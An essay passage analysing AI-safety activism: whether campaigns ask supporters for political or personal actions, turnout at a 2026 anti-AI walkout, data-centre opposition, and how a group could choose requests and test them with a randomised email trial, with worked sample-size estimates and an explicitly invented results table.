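| Irreplaceable | Join a walkout, host one, sign a demand | None | None |
| Ben AI Safety | Join a local group, call state legislators | None | None |

Twelve of the 14 requests are political and none is personal. The sample isn't random, and a different choice of campaigns would change the count a little. For example, QuitGPT and Gary Marcus both ask people to change what they use, and Kendiukhov suggests personal habits for people who work on AI safety.

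Other campaigns also want political remedies. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. In Britain, Pull The Plug's *About Us* calls on the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. *Do not accept* presents the dangers of AI as mock terms and conditions, and cites Cold War arms agreements as evidence that rivals can stop a race.

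The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations, comes a little closer to consumer action. One of its five lines of work focuses on markets, but it aims to increase demand for better AI products rather than to persuade people to use less AI.

### How many people walked out

About two dozen people protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco office during the October walkout, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). KQED reports rallies across 50 American cities and campuses, more than twice the 22 sites Irreplaceable had listed shortly beforehand. Dozens of students walked out at SUNY Purchase, a state college near New York City, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026).

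If the average site drew between 25 and 60 people, the whole walkout drew between 1,250 and 3,000. That is a guess based on two sites, and one big rally elsewhere would raise it a lot.

The number of sites seems to have limited the total more than the size of each crowd did. Free America, which organised walkouts in January 2026 over immigration raids and other grievances, reports more than 900 events and tens of thousands of participants. That is about 20 to 110 people per event, so the AI crowds may have been fairly normal for a walkout. The anti-Trump No Kings coalition, which has been organising for longer, drew thousands the weekend before, according to KQED's *No Kings Draws Crowds With Focus On Early Voting* (2026).

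Many of those who walked out may have been worried about something other than catastrophe. Irreplaceable promoted the event with warnings from AI researchers, including Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon. But students at SUNY Purchase told News 12 about entry-level coding jobs and classmates who can't write an essay without AI. NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026) lists jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety as topics that speakers in Boston were expected to discuss.

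A few people can also get results without a crowd. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) describes his first year running ControlAI's work in Canada. He personally briefed more than 135 of the country's roughly 430 federal lawmakers for at least half an hour each, and over 40 parliamentarians now publicly support the group's statement. A lawmaker's public support is closer to a change in the law than a head count is, though it doesn't commit the lawmaker to a particular bill. The work is also a full-time job, so it isn't a good model for the arts reporter, who has only evenings free.

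### Whether the lack of personal actions made campaigns political

Campaigners may ask for political action because they have no personal action to suggest that compares with turning down a thermostat. If that were the main reason, we would expect them to switch to personal requests whenever a personal action is available.

Someone who objects to the electricity data centres use can take personal action by using AI less. Tom's Guide's *Would you give up ChatGPT to stop AI data centers?* put that choice to readers the day after the walkout. Yet Food & Water Watch, which objects to data centres as well as superintelligence, asks its supporters to write to Congress. This suggests that campaigners can prefer politics even when they have a household action to offer. The evidence is rough, because asking fewer questions saves only a tiny amount of electricity and campaigners may have ignored the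 option for that reason.

The history of the nuclear freeze also counts against this explanation. People had almost nothing to give up at home in the 1960s and 1970s either, so the lack of household actions can't explain why a mass movement appeared in the early 1980s. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) points to a simple proposal and a frightening political climate. In 1980 the defence analyst Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Ronald Reagan then took office, and his officials talked as if the country could survive a nuclear war. The rally in Central Park came just over two years after Forsberg's proposal.

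At least three other causes could have made AI campaigns political. One is that there are few developers to restrain. In November 2026, four nonprofits asked a court to freeze frontier AI development and needed to sue only five companies (Nagle 2026, *Just the Docs*), whereas greenhouse gas emissions come from too many drivers and cattle farmers to sue them all. But an American lawsuit against American companies doesn't stop developers in China, which is partly why so many campaigns want a treaty.

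Another cause is that the experts who warn about AI mostly propose laws and treaties. People who accept MIRI's proposal for an off-switch, for example, will naturally try to influence the governments that could build it. Climate scientists recommend laws too, but many also tell people to drive less and eat less meat, so climate groups can cite experts whether they ask people to push for laws or to change their own habits.

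The organisers' backgrounds may matter even more. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national union leaders founded Irreplaceable, KQED reports. They already knew how to run rallies and lobby Congress. The walkout's 22 partner groups included the Sunrise Movement and the Campus Climate Network, which campaign politically on climate change although their members have plenty of household actions to choose from. Craven gives her readers political tasks on every subject, and she compares Congress's inaction on AI with its inaction on climate.

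Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* shows how deliberately a group can choose what to ask of supporters. The group wants to build a base of supporters in 2026, agree on a shared agenda in 2027, press candidates in the 2028 election, and have binding federal rules in place by January 2030. The timetable doesn't include asking people to cancel AI subscriptions.

The evidence can't fully separate these causes, partly because they overlap. For example, experts may call for laws because there are few companies to regulate. But organisers' habits and experts' remedies probably explain most of the tilt toward political requests. The lack of personal actions seems to play a smaller part, by leaving these groups with little else to ask for. The case for it as a cause would be stronger if someone invented an effective household action against AI catastrophe and these groups then started recommending it.

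### Data centres as a way in

Data centres have drawn many people into AI politics because residents can see what they are fighting and can often influence the decision. A council votes on a planning application on a known date, and a few dozen people can fill the room. Local opposition grew sharply between the two rounds of the Annenberg survey in 2026.

Most of the stated reasons have little to do with catastrophe. Protesters outside OpenAI carried signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and Irreplaceable lists data centres alongside electric bills, layoffs and AI's effects on children. Pull The Plug, which tries to support existing data-centre campaigns, says it is concerned about industries, communities and the environment.

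Nobody seems to have measured how many opponents of data centres also fear losing control of AI. One way to find out would be to ask residents whether they would still object if the company supplied its own clean power, used almost no local water and cut everyone's electricity bill. Someone who wants to slow the development of superintelligence would still have a reason to object, while someone worried about water might not.

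Blocking one data centre also does little to reduce the risk. A $2 billion project is about a quarter of one per cent of the $740 billion that the four largest technology companies plan to spend in 2026, and the company can apply to build in another county. Many refusals could limit the computing power available for training, as could the national moratorium that Craven's script asks Congress for. Campaigners therefore need to persuade residents who attend planning meetings to support a moratorium too, and those who came about their bills may not agree.

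The nuclear freeze campaign offers a better way to use local politics. According to Lovely, activists first put a freeze proposal on the ballot in three districts in western Massachusetts, where Reagan had won, and 59 per cent of voters approved it. Similar measures then passed almost everywhere they appeared, in votes covering about a third of the American electorate.

Those voters were deciding about the arms race itself, whereas residents who vote down a data centre may only be telling the company to build it somewhere else. AI campaigners could ask residents to sign a petition for a local ballot measure that calls on Congress to pause the development of superintelligence. The measure wouldn't bind anyone, but the signatures would be easy to count, and if it passed, the area's representatives would learn where their voters stand on the danger.

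### Six steps for choosing a request

Suppose a group in California has 6,000 people on its mailing list. Many of them wrote in after Jacob Coxon's resignation and asked what they could do. The group could work through the choice like this:

1. **Fix the outcome.** "Raise awareness" is too vague to guide the choice. The group might decide that it wants its state senator to vote for a law that puts outside auditors inside AI companies, one of the recommendations that Ben AI Safety says went to the governor's office on 18 November 2026. MIRI warns in *Take Action* against doing something just because something must be done, and a named outcome makes that mistake easier to spot.

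2. **List what this audience can carry out.** All 6,000 people can phone a state legislator, but only those with a paid chatbot subscription can cancel one. A student can walk out of a lecture at noon, whereas a nurse can't walk off a ward. A script, a phone number and a suggested time to call would help people who have never done it.

3. **Estimate what each request would achieve.** A rough range is enough to compare a phone call with a signature or a cancelled subscription. The estimate should include how many people will do it, because a powerful request that three people carry out may achieve less than an easy one that 600 do.

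4. **Check whether one request would replace another.** Climate experiments found small effects in both directions, so the group shouldn't assume that adding "and cancel ChatGPT" is harmless or helpful. If it wants to organise a boycott, it also needs to decide what people should use instead and when the boycott would end.

5. **State the effect honestly.** The group could write: "Your call probably won't decide this vote. We need several thousand, and yours would be one of them." Some people will decide not to bother, but those who do call won't feel cheated when nothing changes the next day.

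6. **Offer a next step.** Anyone who calls should soon hear what to do next, such as bringing a friend to meet the senator's staff. Team Human sends people to a page of further actions as soon as they sign.

The estimate is the hardest step. Ben AI Safety's target of 23,552 calls comes from a model of how many messages it takes to pass a law in a state of about 40 million people. That is one call for every 1,700 residents. The number is much more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies, and the right answer could easily be 2,000 or 200,000. A stated target is still useful because people can argue with it.

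Suppose that 23,552 calls would raise the chance of the law passing by 10 percentage points, and that every call contributes equally. If 10 per cent of the group's list made one call each, their 600 calls would raise the chance by about a quarter of a point. A single call would have about a 1 in 236,000 chance of making the difference. That may be worth five minutes if the law would do a lot of good, but it is a much more modest claim than Ben AI Safety's line that "there are worlds where" these calls prevent human extinction. Callers need to know how likely those worlds are.

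High stakes make exaggeration tempting. *Do not accept* says AI "will very likely kill everyone" and cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. In that survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the question, put at least a 10 per cent chance on an outcome as bad as extinction. That finding is alarming, but it doesn't support "very likely", and a legislator's aide who checks the source may trust the next caller less.

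The first request can be small if the later ones are more demanding. According to Wiblin, representatives take contact seriously when it is personal and takes effort, so they probably give more weight to a visit from someone speaking in their own words than to a form letter. But a person who has never contacted a politician may be more willing to make that visit after a phone call that went well.

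### A trial with three groups

The Californian group can find out whether to add a personal request by running a randomised trial. A computer divides people on the mailing list into three groups at random, so the groups should differ only by chance before the emails go out. The first gets only a political request, to contact their state senator about the auditing law. The second gets only a personal request, to stop using AI chatbots for a month. The third gets both.

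All three emails should come from the same sender, describe the danger in the same words and be about the same length. Each should also include the same link to the senator's contact page, in the footer for people who get only the personal request. Without that link, the group couldn't record people who gave up chatbots and then decided to write to the senator without being asked.

The main result is the share of people in each test group who contact the senator's office. Clicking the link or promising to call doesn't count. The organization running the test can record emails through a web form and phone calls through a forwarding number, then ask the office for its own tally as a check. It should calculate each share out of everyone assigned to that test group, including people who never opened the email, because those who open emails may be keener than those who don't.

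#### How many people the trial needs

Suppose the group expects 10 per cent of people to contact the senator after the political request alone, and wants to know whether adding the personal request raises this to 13 per cent. It uses a two-sided test because it also wants to know if the addition lowers the share. The usual standards are 5 per cent significance, meaning a 5 per cent chance of finding an effect when the extra request has none, and 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

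For each group, the number of people needed is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87) ÷ (0.13 − 0.10)² ≈ 1,770

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The middle part measures how much the two results would vary by chance, and the last part is the square of the difference the group wants to detect. Three test groups need about 5,310 people, most of the 6,000 on the list.

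Because of the last part of the formula, detecting small differences takes very large samples. Detecting a rise from 10 to 11 per cent takes about 14,700 people per group. If 5 per cent of people would call anyway and the personal request raised that share by a twentieth, to 5.25 per cent, the trial would need about 122,000 per group.

A trial with 1,770 people per group can therefore detect only a fairly large effect, and the climate research suggests that the real effect may be small. If 10 per cent of people in both groups contact the senator, the true difference could still be about 2 percentage points in either direction, so it would be wrong to report that the personal request makes no difference. The simplest choice would then be to leave the personal request out, because cancelling a subscription does so little by itself.

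Few local groups have the 5,310 supporters this trial needed, but they can pool their lists. The walkout's 22 partners could have run it by contributing about 240 people each. Money may be a bigger obstacle. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) considers grassroots groups very underfunded compared with other work on AI safety. Gates isn't a neutral judge, having founded one of those partners, Humans in Control. However, the main expense of a trial run by email is staff time.

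#### Why to ask again after a month

A request that brings in more calls this week may leave people less willing to call again. To check for this, the group should send all three sets of people the same new political request a month later, such as asking the senator to speak at a public meeting, and count completed contacts again.

The following results are invented, with 1,770 people in each group:

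| First request | Contacted the senator in the first week | Contacted the senator after the second request |
|---|---|---|
| Political alone | 177 (10%) | 142 (8%) |
| Personal alone | 18 (1%) | 106 (6%) |
| Both | 230 (13%) | 89 (5%) |

In the first week, asking for both gets 53 more people to make contact than the political request alone. At the second request it gets 53 fewer, so each approach produces 319 contacts in total. A group that needs calls before a vote on Friday would have reason to ask for both. A group that expects to keep asking for years should start with the political request alone, because more people are still taking part after the second request.

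People who first got only the personal request were less likely to respond to the second request than those who started with the political one, but this result is harder to interpret. Giving up chatbots might have made them feel they had done enough, or contacting the senator once might have made it easier for the others to do it again. To distinguish between these explanations, the group would need a fourth set of people who received no request in the first month.

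In this example, the trial would also lead to about 160 fewer contacts in the first week, because some people would get only the personal request instead of the political one. The group therefore shouldn't run the trial just before an important vote.

The group should decide in advance that its main comparison is between the political request alone and both requests together. If it picks the most striking of several comparisons after seeing the results, it is more likely to mistake chance for a real effect.

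### Signs that a request is failing

Some problems show up in the numbers within a few weeks:

- Many people pledge support and few act, as happened with QuitGPT.
- The first step is also the last. If 10,000 people sign a statement and 50 do anything afterwards, the campaign has collected names without building much of a movement.
- Most of the callers live outside the legislator's district, so the office has little reason to care what they think.
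- Supporters leave when a company fixes a nearer problem, such as their electricity bills.
- The campaign makes more and more calls, but no legislator changes position.

Exhausted volunteers are another warning sign. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who put her degree on hold to volunteer with PauseAI. She has handed out leaflets, given talks and helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned. She believes AI could cause extinction within two years, and says she cries about it a few times a week. A movement benefits from people this committed, but it should notice when the work is wearing them out, and it can't expect the same commitment from everyone on a mailing list.

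Organisers should decide before they start what result would make them stop. Ben AI Safety has made this fairly easy by publishing milestones of 50 calls by 1 December 2026, 203 by 1 January, 818 by 1 February and eventually 23,552 by 1 May. The milestones are based on growth that starts slowly and then speeds up, so organisers could easily excuse a failing campaign, which would also start slowly. If the total is still near 200 in February, they should change the request rather than wait for growth to speed up.
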